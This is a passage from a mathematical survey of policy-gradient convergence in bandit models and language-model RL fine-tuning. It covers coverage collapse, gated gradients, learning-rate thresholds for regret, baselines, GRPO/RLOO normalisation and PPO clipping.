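In the proof, training goes through a collapse and then a recovery. During the collapse, probability moves from the poor responses mostly to the second-best one, which raises the average reward. The probability of the best response stays between a third and about four times the combined probability of the poor responses, so it falls close to zero as theirs does.

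When there are many poor responses, the best response and each poor response fall behind the second-best at nearly the same rate. The components of the gradient sum to zero, so when the second-best response's logit rises, the $m$ poor responses share the corresponding fall, and each of their logits drops by only about $1/m$ as much. The best response's logit also hardly moves, because its gradient is scaled by its small probability. If a single poor response with probability 1/2 replaces the whole group, its logit falls quickly and the reward gap soon dominates the gradient. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and small steps, the best response's probability then falls to a minimum of about 0.025. With 1,000 poor responses and no KL penalty, the proof shows that it falls below $10^{-26}$.

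Probabilities this low take a very long time to reach. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\eta=1/5$ and no penalty, the combined probability of the poor responses shrinks roughly like $1/(\eta t)$. After 10,000 steps, the expected reward has risen from 0.50 to about 0.996, while the best response's probability has fallen from 1/6 to about 0.0003 and the coverage coefficient has risen from 6 to roughly 3,000. Even if the poor responses disappeared at that moment, the best response would need more than two million steps to catch up.

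The best response's odds have to recover that far because a policy that gives the second-best response more probability than the best one has a suboptimality gap greater than $\varepsilon$. The proof bounds how fast these odds can grow from their low point, which gives the bound on $T$.

A KL penalty does not prevent training from stalling in this problem. The best response starts half as probable as the second-best and must become at least twice as probable to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, so its odds against the second-best must grow by at least a factor of four. The penalised optimum multiplies those odds by $e^{3\varepsilon/\beta}$, which requires $\beta\le 3\varepsilon/\log 4\approx 2.2\varepsilon$. A penalty this weak has no noticeable effect until the collapse is already severe. Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep resetting the reference policy, which a later section covers with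 other uses of KL penalties.

### Why sampling from the starting policy is so much easier

Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without any training. On the same problem, each draw has a 1/6 chance of being the best response, so 26 draws have a more than 99 percent chance of including it. Huang and colleagues note that, in general, the chance that none of the draws is optimal is at most the starting policy's coverage coefficient divided by $N$.

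The comparison makes best-of-$N$ look slightly better than it is. Best-of-$N$ has to repeat the draws for every new request, whereas training is done once. Best-of-$N$ also needs scores precise enough to distinguish 1 from 0.997. But the exact gradient uses those same precise rewards, so lack of information does not explain the slow training.

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ there are 1,002 responses, so a uniform policy has a coverage coefficient of 1,002 and is far worse than the theorem's starting policy. Yet the previous section's bound for a uniform start, adjusted to a learning rate of 1/5, guarantees accuracy $\varepsilon$ within 7 billion steps. The theorem's policy needs at least $4\times10^{25}$ steps because it favours the second-best response over the best.

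### Exponential time in multi-step problems

Even a uniform start can fail when each action affects later ones. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, study problems with many states, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. Li and colleagues construct a problem with a set of states $\mathcal S$ and at most three actions per state, in which exact gradient ascent needs at least

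$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average suboptimality gap down to 0.07. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that they do not spell out. The policy starts out uniform, and training visits all states equally often at the start of an episode.

The delay builds up along a chain of states. Each main state takes at least on the order of t^1.5 steps to converge, where t is the number of steps taken by the state two places earlier. If an early state takes 1,000 steps, this scaling gives about 32,000 steps for the state two places later, 5.6 million for the state two places after that, and 13 billion for the state another two places along.

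In the bandit model a whole response is a single action, so this chain of delays cannot arise, and Huang and colleagues' result does not depend on one. Their result also differs from earlier slow-convergence results for bandits, whose bounds depend on how rarely the initial policy gives the best response and become mild when that response is common. However, Li and colleagues' problem is already hard at a modest accuracy, whereas the number of steps in Huang and colleagues' bound grows very large only as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

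### Gating out the poor responses

Since common poor responses cause the collapse, one remedy is to reduce their influence on the gradient. Mei and Osband study a method called Delightful Policy Gradient. It computes each response's advantage, $U(a)=r(a)-J$, and its surprisal, $-\log\pi(a)$, which is large for rare responses. The product of the two is the response's "delight". The method multiplies the response's contribution to the gradient by a gate

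$$w(a)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{U(a)\,(-\log\pi(a))}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the gate keeps every response with above-average reward and discards the rest. The logit of response $a$ then moves in proportion to

$$w(a)\,\pi(a)\,U(a)\;-\;\pi(a)\sum_i w(i)\,\pi(i)\,U(i).$$

When all gates are open, the sum is zero and this is the ordinary gradient. Discarding the poor responses makes the sum positive, and subtracting it then lowers the gradient most for the most probable response. In the three-response example, the zero-temperature gradient is 0.044 for the best response and 0.010 for the second-best, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 under the ordinary gradient, so the best response gains on the second-best from the first step.

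At a positive temperature, the gate needs the surprisal as well as the advantage. A gate that used the advantage alone would give a poor response the same weight however rare it became. With surprisal, the weight of a poor response is at most $\pi(a)^{|U(a)|/\tau}$, which goes to zero as $\pi(a)$ does.

Mei and Osband prove that close to a policy that always gives the second-best response, the best response's logit grows faster, provided the best response has at least $1/K$ of the probability $s$ that the other responses share. For the zero-temperature version with very small steps, the time until the best response catches up, or the policy leaves this neighbourhood, is at most

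$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,s}\,\log\frac{\pi(\text{second-best})}{\pi(\text{best})}.$$

They describe this bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, which holds for a fixed $s$, but $s$ is small when the policy is very close to the corner. Under the theorem's condition, $1/s$ is at least $1/(Kp)$, so the bound still grows at least in proportion to $1/p$ for a given number of responses. The ordinary gradient has the same problem once the poor responses are gone. With two responses, the best response gains at the rate $2\Delta pq$ under the ordinary gradient and $2\Delta pq^2$ under the gated one, so gating doesn't speed up recovery, though it helps by preventing most of the fall.

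The gated gradient doesn't prevent all stalling at the second-best response. With rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 and probabilities 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10, the zero-temperature gated gradient is 0.002 for the best response and 0.005 for the second-best. Nearby policies behave the same way, so the policies near the corner from which the second-best response still gains have positive measure, contrary to Mei and Osband's claim that they have measure zero. The ordinary gradient favours the second-best response much more strongly there, at 0.003 and 0.069. Mei and Osband also prove convergence to the best response at a rate of $1/t$, but the update in that proof leaves out the factor $\pi(a)$, as natural policy gradient does, so the proof doesn't establish whether the gated gradient converges to the best response.

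Experiments support the practical benefit of gating. In one, a three-response bandit starts with nearly all the probability on the second-best response. As the reward gap $\Delta$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, the time to escape grows roughly in proportion to $1/\Delta$ with gating, and it grows considerably faster without gating. In another, a small neural network is trained to give the same wrong answer for every image of a handwritten digit, and then learns from rewards. After 10,000 steps, the gated method has about the same error however long the bad training lasted, while the ordinary method does worse after longer bad training.

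Gating can also hurt when situations share parameters. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, one parameter sets the probability of an action that earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in another, equally likely one. The ordinary gradient correctly drives this probability to zero. The zero-temperature gate discards the update from the large loss and settles at a probability of 1/11, for an average loss of about 4. Osband (2026) finds in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* that delight also fails for a rare action whose reward varies widely.

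### How special the construction is

Huang and colleagues' worst-case problem requires the second-best response to start out more probable than the best, so it does not show how often collapse occurs in practice. Swapping the two starting probabilities prevents the collapse, because the expression at the start of this section is then positive at every step. Whether language models usually assign more probability to a passable answer than to the best one is an empirical question, and it probably varies from prompt to prompt.

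The stall also reduces reward only slightly in this construction. A policy that always gives the second-best response earns $3\varepsilon$ less than one that always gives the best, a difference few developers would notice at $\varepsilon=0.001$. But the policy has lost its ability to produce the best response, which matters if someone later wants to draw many samples and keep the best.

The stall can be worse in other problems. Huang and colleagues also run a milder version with rewards of 1 and 0.8 for the two best responses and 0 for 100 others. The best response starts with probability 1/16 and the second-best with 1/3. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and a weak KL penalty, training takes 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. The run shows that the effect can occur without a tiny reward gap, but not that it is typical, because they chose these numbers to make the plateau visible.

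There is less evidence from larger systems. *Sampling Through the Lens of Sequential Decision Making* (2022) compares the softmax gravity well with a sharp dip in performance during training on image retrieval and clustering. The resemblance is loose, because the reward keeps rising during coverage collapse. Evidence on plateaus and lost coverage in language models comes later, along with the effect of shared parameters, which the tabular model excludes.

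Coverage collapse cannot occur in one common kind of training, where a program scores each answer as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, at least in the tabular model with exact gradients. The expected reward on a prompt is then the probability of an optimal response, so reward cannot rise while that probability falls. Collapse needs at least three levels of reward, as with partial credit or the graded scores of a learned reward model.

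## What changes when the gradient comes from one sampled response

The stalls described so far occurred with exact gradients. When a policy learns from one sampled response at a time, chance can also cause a stall. The policy may draw the second-best response several times early on, reinforce it each time, and then hardly ever draw the best one. It eventually recovers, but how much reward it loses first depends heavily on the learning rate.

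### The average update is the exact gradient

When the policy draws response $A$ and observes reward $Y$, each logit $\theta_a$ changes by $\eta(\mathbf 1\{A=a\}-\pi(a))Y$. In the three-response example these changes averaged to the exact gradient. The same holds in general, since averaging over the possible draws $b$ gives

$$\eta\sum_b \pi(b)\,\bigl(\mathbf 1\{b=a\}-\pi(a)\bigr)\,r(b)=\eta\,\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-J\bigr).$$

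This is $\eta$ times the exact gradient, so the estimate is unbiased.

If the gradient estimate is unbiased and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, standard theory shows that the gradient goes to zero. This does not guarantee a good policy, because the gradient also vanishes as the probability of a bad response approaches one.

### Noise that shrinks with progress

Write $g$ for the sampled gradient. The smoothness bound from the exact case shows that one sampled step raises the expected reward, on average, by at least

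$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2-\tfrac54\,\eta^2\,\mathbb E\|g\|^2 .$$

The first term is progress and the second is noise. If the noise stayed constant, it would exceed the progress once the gradient became small, unless the learning rate shrank too. Most earlier analyses therefore used shrinking learning rates, often with a penalty or a variance-reduction technique, and proved convergence rates of about $1/\sqrt t$ or slower.

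*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the noise in the sampled gradient shrinks on its own as the exact gradient shrinks. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0.8. When they are equally likely, the expected squared length of the sampled gradient is 0.41 and the length of the exact gradient is 0.071. When the better response has probability 0.99, they are 0.013 and 0.0028. Both shrink by a similar factor because drawing a response with probability 0.99 hardly moves the logits, and the other response is rarely drawn.

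In general, for $K$ responses with rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\mathbb E\|g\|^2\le\frac{8K^{3/2}}{\rho^2}\,\|\nabla J\|,$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest difference between any two mean rewards. The bound is loose: the factor is 566 in the two-response example, where the actual ratio is about 5. The curvature of the objective is also at most three times the length of the gradient. Multiplying the two bounds makes the noise term proportional to $\eta^2\|\nabla J\|^2$, so a small enough constant learning rate keeps it below the progress term. Mei and colleagues use $\eta=\rho^2/(40K^{3/2})$.

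With this learning rate, the average squared gradient over $T$ steps falls like $1/T$, with a constant that doesn't depend on the starting policy. This guarantee, too, can hold while the policy is stuck on the second-best response.

### Why a neglected response comes up again

The noise fades near the wrong answer as well as the right one, so a policy could in principle get stuck on the wrong answer. The softmax prevents this by slowing the policy's approach to it. Suppose that in the two-response example the policy draws the second-best response every time. Each draw raises that response's logit lead over the best one by $1.6\,\eta$ times the best response's probability, so the lead grows more and more slowly. After $t$ draws, the best response's probability is about $1/(1.6\,\eta t)$.

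Mei and colleagues state that no response's probability falls faster than on the order of $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps $t$ is infinite, so the best response is certain to be sampled eventually.

The policy can still take a long time to draw the best response. With $\eta=1$, a policy that has drawn only the second-best response for 1,000 steps has about a 1.3 percent chance of continuing to a million steps without drawing the best. With $\eta=10$, the chance is about 65 percent.

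From these findings Mei and colleagues derive almost sure convergence to the best response and an expected suboptimality gap of at most

$$\frac{80\,K^{3/2}}{\rho^2\,\mathbb E[c^2]\,t},$$

where $c$ is again the lowest probability that the best response has during training, now a random quantity. In the three-response example this is at least $260{,}000/t$, compared with $125/t$ for exact gradients. They also construct problems in which the expected gap stays above 90 percent of the reward gap for a time inversely proportional to the best response's starting probability.

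Lattimore reports that Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?*, found a small error in the 2023 paper's argument that regret grows like $\log n$ over $n$ draws. Lattimore thinks the repaired argument probably gives a power of $\log n$ instead.

### Convergence at any constant learning rate

The learning rates in the 2023 theory are tiny. *Small steps no more* gives an example with four responses whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The smallest difference is 0.15, so the older theory requires a learning rate below

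$$\frac{0.15^2}{40\times 4^{3/2}}\approx 0.00007.$$

The newer theorem allows any constant learning rate, whether 0.00007 or 1,000. Large steps make the smoothness bound useless, so the proof instead uses how often the policy draws each response. With probability 1, the policy draws a response infinitely often if and only if its probabilities over all steps sum to infinity.

The proof first shows that the policy draws at least two different responses infinitely often. If it eventually drew only one, the probabilities of all the others, summed over all steps, would be finite. Every logit would then move a finite total distance and so stay bounded. But with bounded logits, every response's probability stays above some positive level, so the policy would draw the others again, a contradiction.

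Next, suppose that the policy draws the best response only finitely often. The average reward eventually stays above the reward of the worst response that the policy draws infinitely often, so this bad response's logit drifts down and is bounded above. The best response's logit is bounded below because its total movement is finite. The ratio of the bad response's probability to the best response's therefore stays bounded. But over all steps, the bad response's probabilities have an infinite sum and the best response's have a finite one, which is impossible with a bounded ratio. So the policy draws the best response infinitely often, and a similar argument eliminates the other responses one at a time, starting with the worst.

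The proof removes rival responses in order of mean reward, so it assumes that all mean rewards differ, not just that the best response is unique. The paper conjectures that the result holds without this assumption but does not prove it. This matters for text, where many wrong answers may earn the same reward of 0.

The theorem doesn't limit the waiting time, which can be extremely long at large learning rates. With the two responses at rewards 1 and 0.8, an even start and $\eta=100$, half of all runs draw the second-best response first. This raises its logit by 40 and lowers the other by 40. The best response's probability is then $e^{-80}$, or about $2\times10^{-35}$, so drawing it takes more than $10^{34}$ samples on average. Such a run still converges in the theorem's sense. In the same paper's simulations, some runs at large learning rates are still stuck after a million steps. The paper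 proves a rate of about $\log T/T$ for the average suboptimality gap, but the rate holds only after some point in time that the paper doesn't bound.

### Learning-rate thresholds for low regret

Regret is a more useful measure here because it adds up the reward lost on each draw while the policy is still converging. Expected regret can be large even if every run converges, since a few runs may stay stuck for a very long time.

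For two responses the limit on the learning rate is the reward gap $\Delta$. According to Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Baudry and colleagues show that regret is logarithmic below this limit and may not be above it. Lattimore's version of their calculation replaces the separate draws by a continuous random process with the same average movement and the same variance. Let $p$ be the best response's probability and $M=(1-p)/p$ the odds against it. If the reward noise has variance 1, the average of $M$ changes at the rate

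$$2\eta\,(\eta-\Delta)\,p(1-p)\,M .$$

The part with $\Delta$ comes from learning, which lowers the odds against the best response. The part with $\eta^2$ comes from noise in the logits, which raises the average odds. Odds are exponential in the logits, so a random move in the wrong direction adds more to the odds than an equal move in the right direction removes. Learning outweighs noise only if $\eta<\Delta$.

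The learning rate needs to be smaller when there are more responses. According to Lattimore's summary, Baudry and colleagues prove that for any learning rate above $3\log 3/(k-1)$ with $k$ responses, some problem with a reward gap of at least 1/2 makes regret eventually grow at least as fast as $n^{2/3}$. For 1,000 responses, that threshold is 0.0033. When all the other responses are worse than the best by the same amount $\Delta$, they prove logarithmic regret for learning rates of order $\Delta/k$, and they suggest that this may be the right order in general.

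Lattimore's regret bound, a constant times $k\log(k)\log(n)/\eta$, doesn't require equal gaps and allows several responses to tie for best. His condition for $n$ draws is

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest reward gaps, leaving out responses that tie for best. The proof needs such small steps only to ensure that the best response's logit never falls far behind another's. Once the best response is well ahead, a much larger learning rate would be safe, but the policy has no way to observe when that happens.

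### How noise picks the winner

The square in $\Delta_{\min}^2$ is not merely an artefact of the proof. In his continuous-time paper, Lattimore studies the rewards

$$(1,\;1-\Delta,\;0,\;\dots,\;0),$$

two good responses and many poor ones, starting from a uniform policy. This resembles the problem behind coverage collapse, in which the more common of two good responses gains faster while poor responses are still common. With exact gradients, an even start is safe. With sampled rewards, noise gives one of the good responses a small lead, and the same mechanism then enlarges it.

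Lattimore approximates the logit difference between the two good responses in this early phase by a normal distribution with mean $2(e^{s/2}-1)\Delta$ and variance $\eta(e^s-1)$, where $s$ measures how far the phase has progressed. The mean and standard deviation both grow like $e^{s/2}$, so their ratio approaches $2\Delta/\sqrt\eta$. For a reward gap of $\Delta=0.1$, this approximation gives the second-best response a 26 percent chance of ending up with the larger logit at $\eta=0.1$, about 2 percent at $\eta=0.01$ and less than one in a billion at $\eta=0.001$.

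By the time the poor responses have nearly disappeared, one response may have almost all the probability. If it is the second-best, the policy is in the slow two-response case described earlier, with a very poor starting point. Lattimore proves that for learning rates between a constant times $\Delta^2$ and a constant divided by $k$, expected regret is at least proportional to $n\Delta$. This means that in a fixed share of runs, the policy has not settled on the best response after $n$ draws and may still favour the second-best.

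The proof covers only the continuous process, and it assumes that only the rewards of the two good responses are noisy. In his simulations, the ordinary algorithm behaves the same way.

### Do the newest results agree?

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, seem to contradict this. They prove logarithmic regret for learning rates of order $\Delta_{\min}/k$, both in the same continuous process and for the ordinary algorithm, where $\eta\le\Delta_{\min}/(2k)$ is enough if rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a small gap this bound is far larger than $\Delta^2$, so at some learning rates their theorem gives logarithmic regret and the earlier one gives linear regret.

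The number of responses resolves the conflict. Lattimore's lower bound needs at least $C\log(n/\Delta)$ responses, where $C$ is a large constant that he does not specify. Even with $C=1$, a gap of 0.001 and a million draws require 21 responses. Jia and Ouyang's bound contains the factor

$$(1+C')^{k-1},$$

in which $C'$ is at least $\Delta_{\max}/\Delta_{\min}$. For 21 responses and gaps from 0.001 to 1, this factor exceeds $10^{60}$. Regret over a million draws cannot exceed a million, so their bound allows the policy to lose reward at a constant rate throughout.

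The two theorems apply to different stretches of training. With a fixed number of responses, Lattimore's condition holds until $n$ reaches about $\Delta e^{k/C}$. Regret can grow linearly up to that point and logarithmically much later. At the learning rates where both theorems apply, regret reaches an amount exponential in $k$, so Jia and Ouyang could not have removed the exponential factor entirely, though the true exponent may be much smaller than theirs.

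A less extreme case has four responses with reward gaps from 0.1 to 1 and a million draws. Lattimore's condition allows a learning rate of about 0.0000055, so the million draws can move any logit by at most 5.5 in total, and the typical movement is much smaller. The expression in his bound comes to 14 million with the hidden constant set to 1, and to over 600 million with the constants in his proof.

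Jia and Ouyang's exact condition, which is slightly looser than $\Delta_{\min}/(2k)$, permits a learning rate about 4,000 times as large:

| Responses | Rate permitted by Lattimore | Lattimore's bound, constant set to 1 | Rate permitted by Jia and Ouyang | Jia and Ouyang's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0000055 | 14 million | 0.023 | 620,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000054 | 21 million | 0.018 | 22 million |
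| 10 | 0.0000052 | 62 million | 0.009 | $4\times10^{14}$ |

Only one entry is below a million, and even that bound is of little use, because a policy that always drew all four responses equally often would lose at most 525,000 over the same number of draws. After ten million draws, the bound has risen by only a few hundred, while the equal-draw policy has lost at least three million. Jia and Ouyang's result is therefore informative for four responses and long training, but for ten responses it would take hundreds of trillions of draws to become informative.

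### What a baseline changes

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged but can reduce the variance. In the three-response example, using the average reward of 0.6 as the baseline reduces the expected squared length of the sampled gradient from 0.318 to 0.123.

The baseline also changes the direction of individual updates. If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every draw raises the logit of the response drawn, so a response drawn repeatedly by chance becomes more likely to be drawn again. With the baseline of 0.6 and a learning rate of 1, drawing the worst response lowers its logit by 0.42 and raises the other two by 0.12 and 0.30.

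This matters most for natural policy gradient. Its one-sample version adds $\eta Y/\pi(A)$ to the logit of the response drawn, which is also correct on average. But each draw raises that logit by at least $\eta Y$, however likely the response already is, so the chance of drawing anything else shrinks geometrically instead of like $1/t$. If two responses have rewards 1 and 0.8, the policy starts out equally likely to draw either, and $\eta=1$, there is a 36 percent chance that it never draws the better one. Mei and colleagues credit *Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), among others, with showing that the method can fail this way.

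Subtracting the policy's expected reward $J$ from the sampled reward fixes this problem. In the example, $J$ starts at 0.9. Drawing the second-best response now lowers its logit by 0.2, and drawing the best response raises its logit by 0.2, so both updates favour the best response. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2022) proves convergence at a rate of $1/t$ with this baseline and a learning rate that shrinks like $1/t$. In practice, $J$ is hard to obtain because it depends on the true mean rewards, which are unknown.

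The ordinary one-sample update converges without a baseline, so adding one has only the theoretical benefit of a better constant. The noise bound depends on the square of the largest absolute reward after the baseline is subtracted. For rewards between 0 and 1, a baseline of 0.5 halves this maximum, so the 2023 theory allows a learning rate four times as large.

The running average of past rewards can be a harmful baseline when the best response starts with a low probability. In simulations with ten responses, Mei and colleagues started the best response at a probability of 0.02 or 0.03 and found that training was slower with this baseline than without it. The policy mostly drew a suboptimal response, so the baseline settled near that response's reward. If that reward is 0.8 and the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.02, drawing the best response raises its logit by $0.196\,\eta$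 with the baseline and $0.98\,\eta$ without it. The average update is the same, because without the baseline every draw of the other response slightly lowers the best response's logit. The slowdown must therefore come from the smaller random variation, which makes the policy less likely to move away from the suboptimal response early by chance.

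## Sampling groups of responses and reusing old samples

A running average of past rewards mixes scores from many versions of the policy. Many training methods draw a group of responses to the same prompt to get a baseline from the current policy. Some also take several gradient steps on those responses before drawing new ones, so the later steps use samples from an older version of the policy.

### Leave-one-out and normalised rewards

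Let the policy draw $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to one prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. RLOO and GRPO both turn each reward into a weight $w_i$ and estimate the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

The weights are

$$w_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j,\qquad w_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The RLOO baseline uses only the other responses, so the average update is still the exact gradient. GRPO's mean includes $r_i$ itself, but this hardly matters, because $r_i-\bar r$ is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO weight. The important difference is the division by $s$.

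Both sets of weights sum to zero. In the tabular model, the derivative of $\log\pi(y_i)$ with respect to the logit of response $a$ is $\mathbf 1\{y_i=a\}-\pi(a)$, so the $\pi(a)$ terms cancel in the weighted sum. An update from a group therefore changes only the logits of the responses in that group.

### Groups without a signal

If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With right-or-wrong rewards and success probability $p$, this happens with probability

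$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

When the probability of a correct answer is $p=0.01$, about 92 percent of groups of 8 responses are wasted, nearly always because all the answers are wrong. Just as many are wasted when $p=0.99$, because almost all the answers are right. At $p=0.01$, it takes 69 responses per group before half the groups contain a correct answer.

For GRPO, the formula gives 0/0 in these groups. *DUET* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator in its implementation, which makes the weights zero, and excludes such groups from its theorem. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) describes DAPO, a GRPO variant that filters these groups out. If the update then averages over the remaining groups, filtering makes the average step longer but doesn't change its direction.

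Uninformative groups don't bias RLOO, because the few informative groups make up for them on average. The baseline also doesn't cause the zero estimates on hard prompts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, the plain REINFORCE estimate is also zero unless the batch contains a correct response.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

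For right-or-wrong rewards and a large group, $s$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) substitutes this value into the policy gradient and takes it outside the average. The result is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\bigl(2\arcsin\sqrt p\bigr),$$

so GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. For a single prompt, this changes the length of the step but not its direction. When prompts share parameters, it also changes how much each prompt counts. The division multiplies the gradient by 10 at $p=0.01$ and by 2 at $p=0.5$, which gives the hard prompt five times as much relative weight as before.

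The effect is much weaker in small groups. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the averages of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over correct and incorrect responses. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the average GRPO update is $\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}(g^+-g^-)$. Averaging over $k$ for groups of 8 gives multipliers of about 2.6 and 1.9 instead of 10 and 2, so the hard prompt's relative weight rises by a factor of only 1.4.

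With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can shorten a stall at the second-best response. Suppose only the best two responses remain, with reward gap $\Delta$, and the best has a small probability $p$. The standard deviation is then $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $\Delta$ cancels and the best response catches up in about $1/(\eta\sqrt p)$ steps instead of about $1/(2\eta\Delta p)$. For $\eta=0.4$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $p=0.001$, that is 79 steps instead of 6,300. With groups of 8, most of which contain only the second-best response, catching up takes about 470 steps using the average update. These figures assume noiseless rewards. If raters disagree, the division also amplifies their noise.

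### A recursion for the success probability

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) studies GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards as a sequence of rounds. Each round computes the weights from the previous policy, whose success probability is $p_{n-1}$. The new policy maximises the weighted reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference. The analysis leaves out clipping, adds a small $\varepsilon$ to the variance, and assumes each round finds the exact maximum over all possible policies.

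A correct response's weight exceeds an incorrect one's by $1/\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}$. By the exact solution for KL-penalised objectives, the new odds of success are

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

The exponential is greater than 1, so every round leaves the policy more successful than the reference. If the recursion converges, its limit is above $p_{\text{ref}}$ but not necessarily near 1. With $p_{\text{ref}}=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, the success probability rises to 0.75 and then converges to about 0.68.

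Mroueh proves convergence only when the starting point is near the limit and $\beta$ is above a threshold that depends on the limit. The recursion can oscillate. With $p_{\text{ref}}=0.001$, $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the success probability goes from 0.001 to 0.35, back to 0.0015 and up to 0.14. This happens because rare successes get a very large weight, but once successes are common, their weight shrinks and the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference.

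The assumption of an exact maximum is strong. With $\beta=0.1$, the recursion gives a success probability above 99 percent after one round for any prompt that starts above one in a million. When Mroueh trained a small Qwen model with this $\beta$ on grade-school maths problems, average success on test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. Some questions could not improve even in theory, because the model never solved them at the start. Mroueh attributes the rest of the gap from the predicted limits to computational and statistical errors, and proves that if the errors over all rounds add up to $\delta^*$, the final success probability is within $2\delta^*$ of the limit.

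### How large a step is safe

Suk and Duan analyse gradient steps instead of exact maximisation. Their rewards are also right or wrong, but the policy can be any model for which $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ has length at most $G_o$ and changes at a rate of at most $L_o$ as the parameters move. They call $g^+-g^-$ the Gradient Gap and show that

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(g^+-g^-).$$

Take a step of length $\eta$ in a direction $w$ of length 1, and let $m=w\cdot(g^+-g^-)$ measure how well this direction matches the Gradient Gap. The log-odds of success then change by $\eta m$, with an error of at most $(L_o+8G_o^2)\eta^2$. If $m$ is positive and

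$$\eta\le\frac{m}{2(L_o+8G_o^2)},\qquad \eta\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt{L_o}},$$

each step raises the log-odds by at least $\eta m/2$. If $m$ also stays above a positive constant, steps of a fixed length give linear convergence.

This is compatible with the $1/t$ rate for exact gradients, because ordinary gradient steps shrink in proportion to $p(1-p)$ rather than keeping a fixed length. With an exact standard deviation, GRPO's steps shrink only like $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the two-response calculation gives an error of about $1/(\eta t)^2$. With groups of fixed size, the average update gives a $1/t$ rate again, because nearly all groups eventually contain only correct responses.

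Suk and Duan also construct problems in which steps that are too long drive the success probability to zero, even though $m$ is positive at every step. They explain that a step affects incorrect responses very unevenly, and a long one can raise a few of them enough to outweigh the gain in correct ones. The threshold they call sharp is sharp only in its dependence on $m$, $L_o$ and $G_o$, because the shortest step for which they prove collapse is at least 540 times the longest for which they prove convergence.

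When they analyse individual tokens, the safe step length is inversely proportional to response length, which matches GRPO's usual division by that length. As $p$ approaches 1, their simplified condition requires steps proportional to $1-p$, but GRPO's steps shrink only in proportion to $\sqrt{1-p}$. They suggest this mismatch may explain why training often levels off below 100 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it doesn't prove that training will stall.

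Their application to GRPO also uses the average gradient. A sampled step can point the wrong way and make $m$ negative, and the condition then allows only a step of length zero.

Some other guarantees for GRPO bound only the size of the gradient. *TIC-GRPO* (2025), for example, gives such guarantees for several variants, using learning rates inversely proportional to the number of updates per batch. Suk and Duan note that bounding the gradient is weaker than bounding the reward.

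### Importance weights and clipping

After the first update on a batch, the responses no longer come from the current policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses. Multiplying each reward by $\rho$ makes the average over old samples equal the current policy's expected reward, so the gradient of this average is also correct on average.

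Large ratios make this estimate noisy. PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO, therefore maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $A$ is the response's reward after subtracting a baseline, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearer endpoint. Once a good response's ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, or a bad one's falls below $1-\epsilon$, its contribution to the gradient is zero. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good response with an initial probability of 0.01 stops contributing once its probability reaches 0.012. All ratios equal 1 at the first step, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) observes that clipping stays inactive if the learning rate is small enough.

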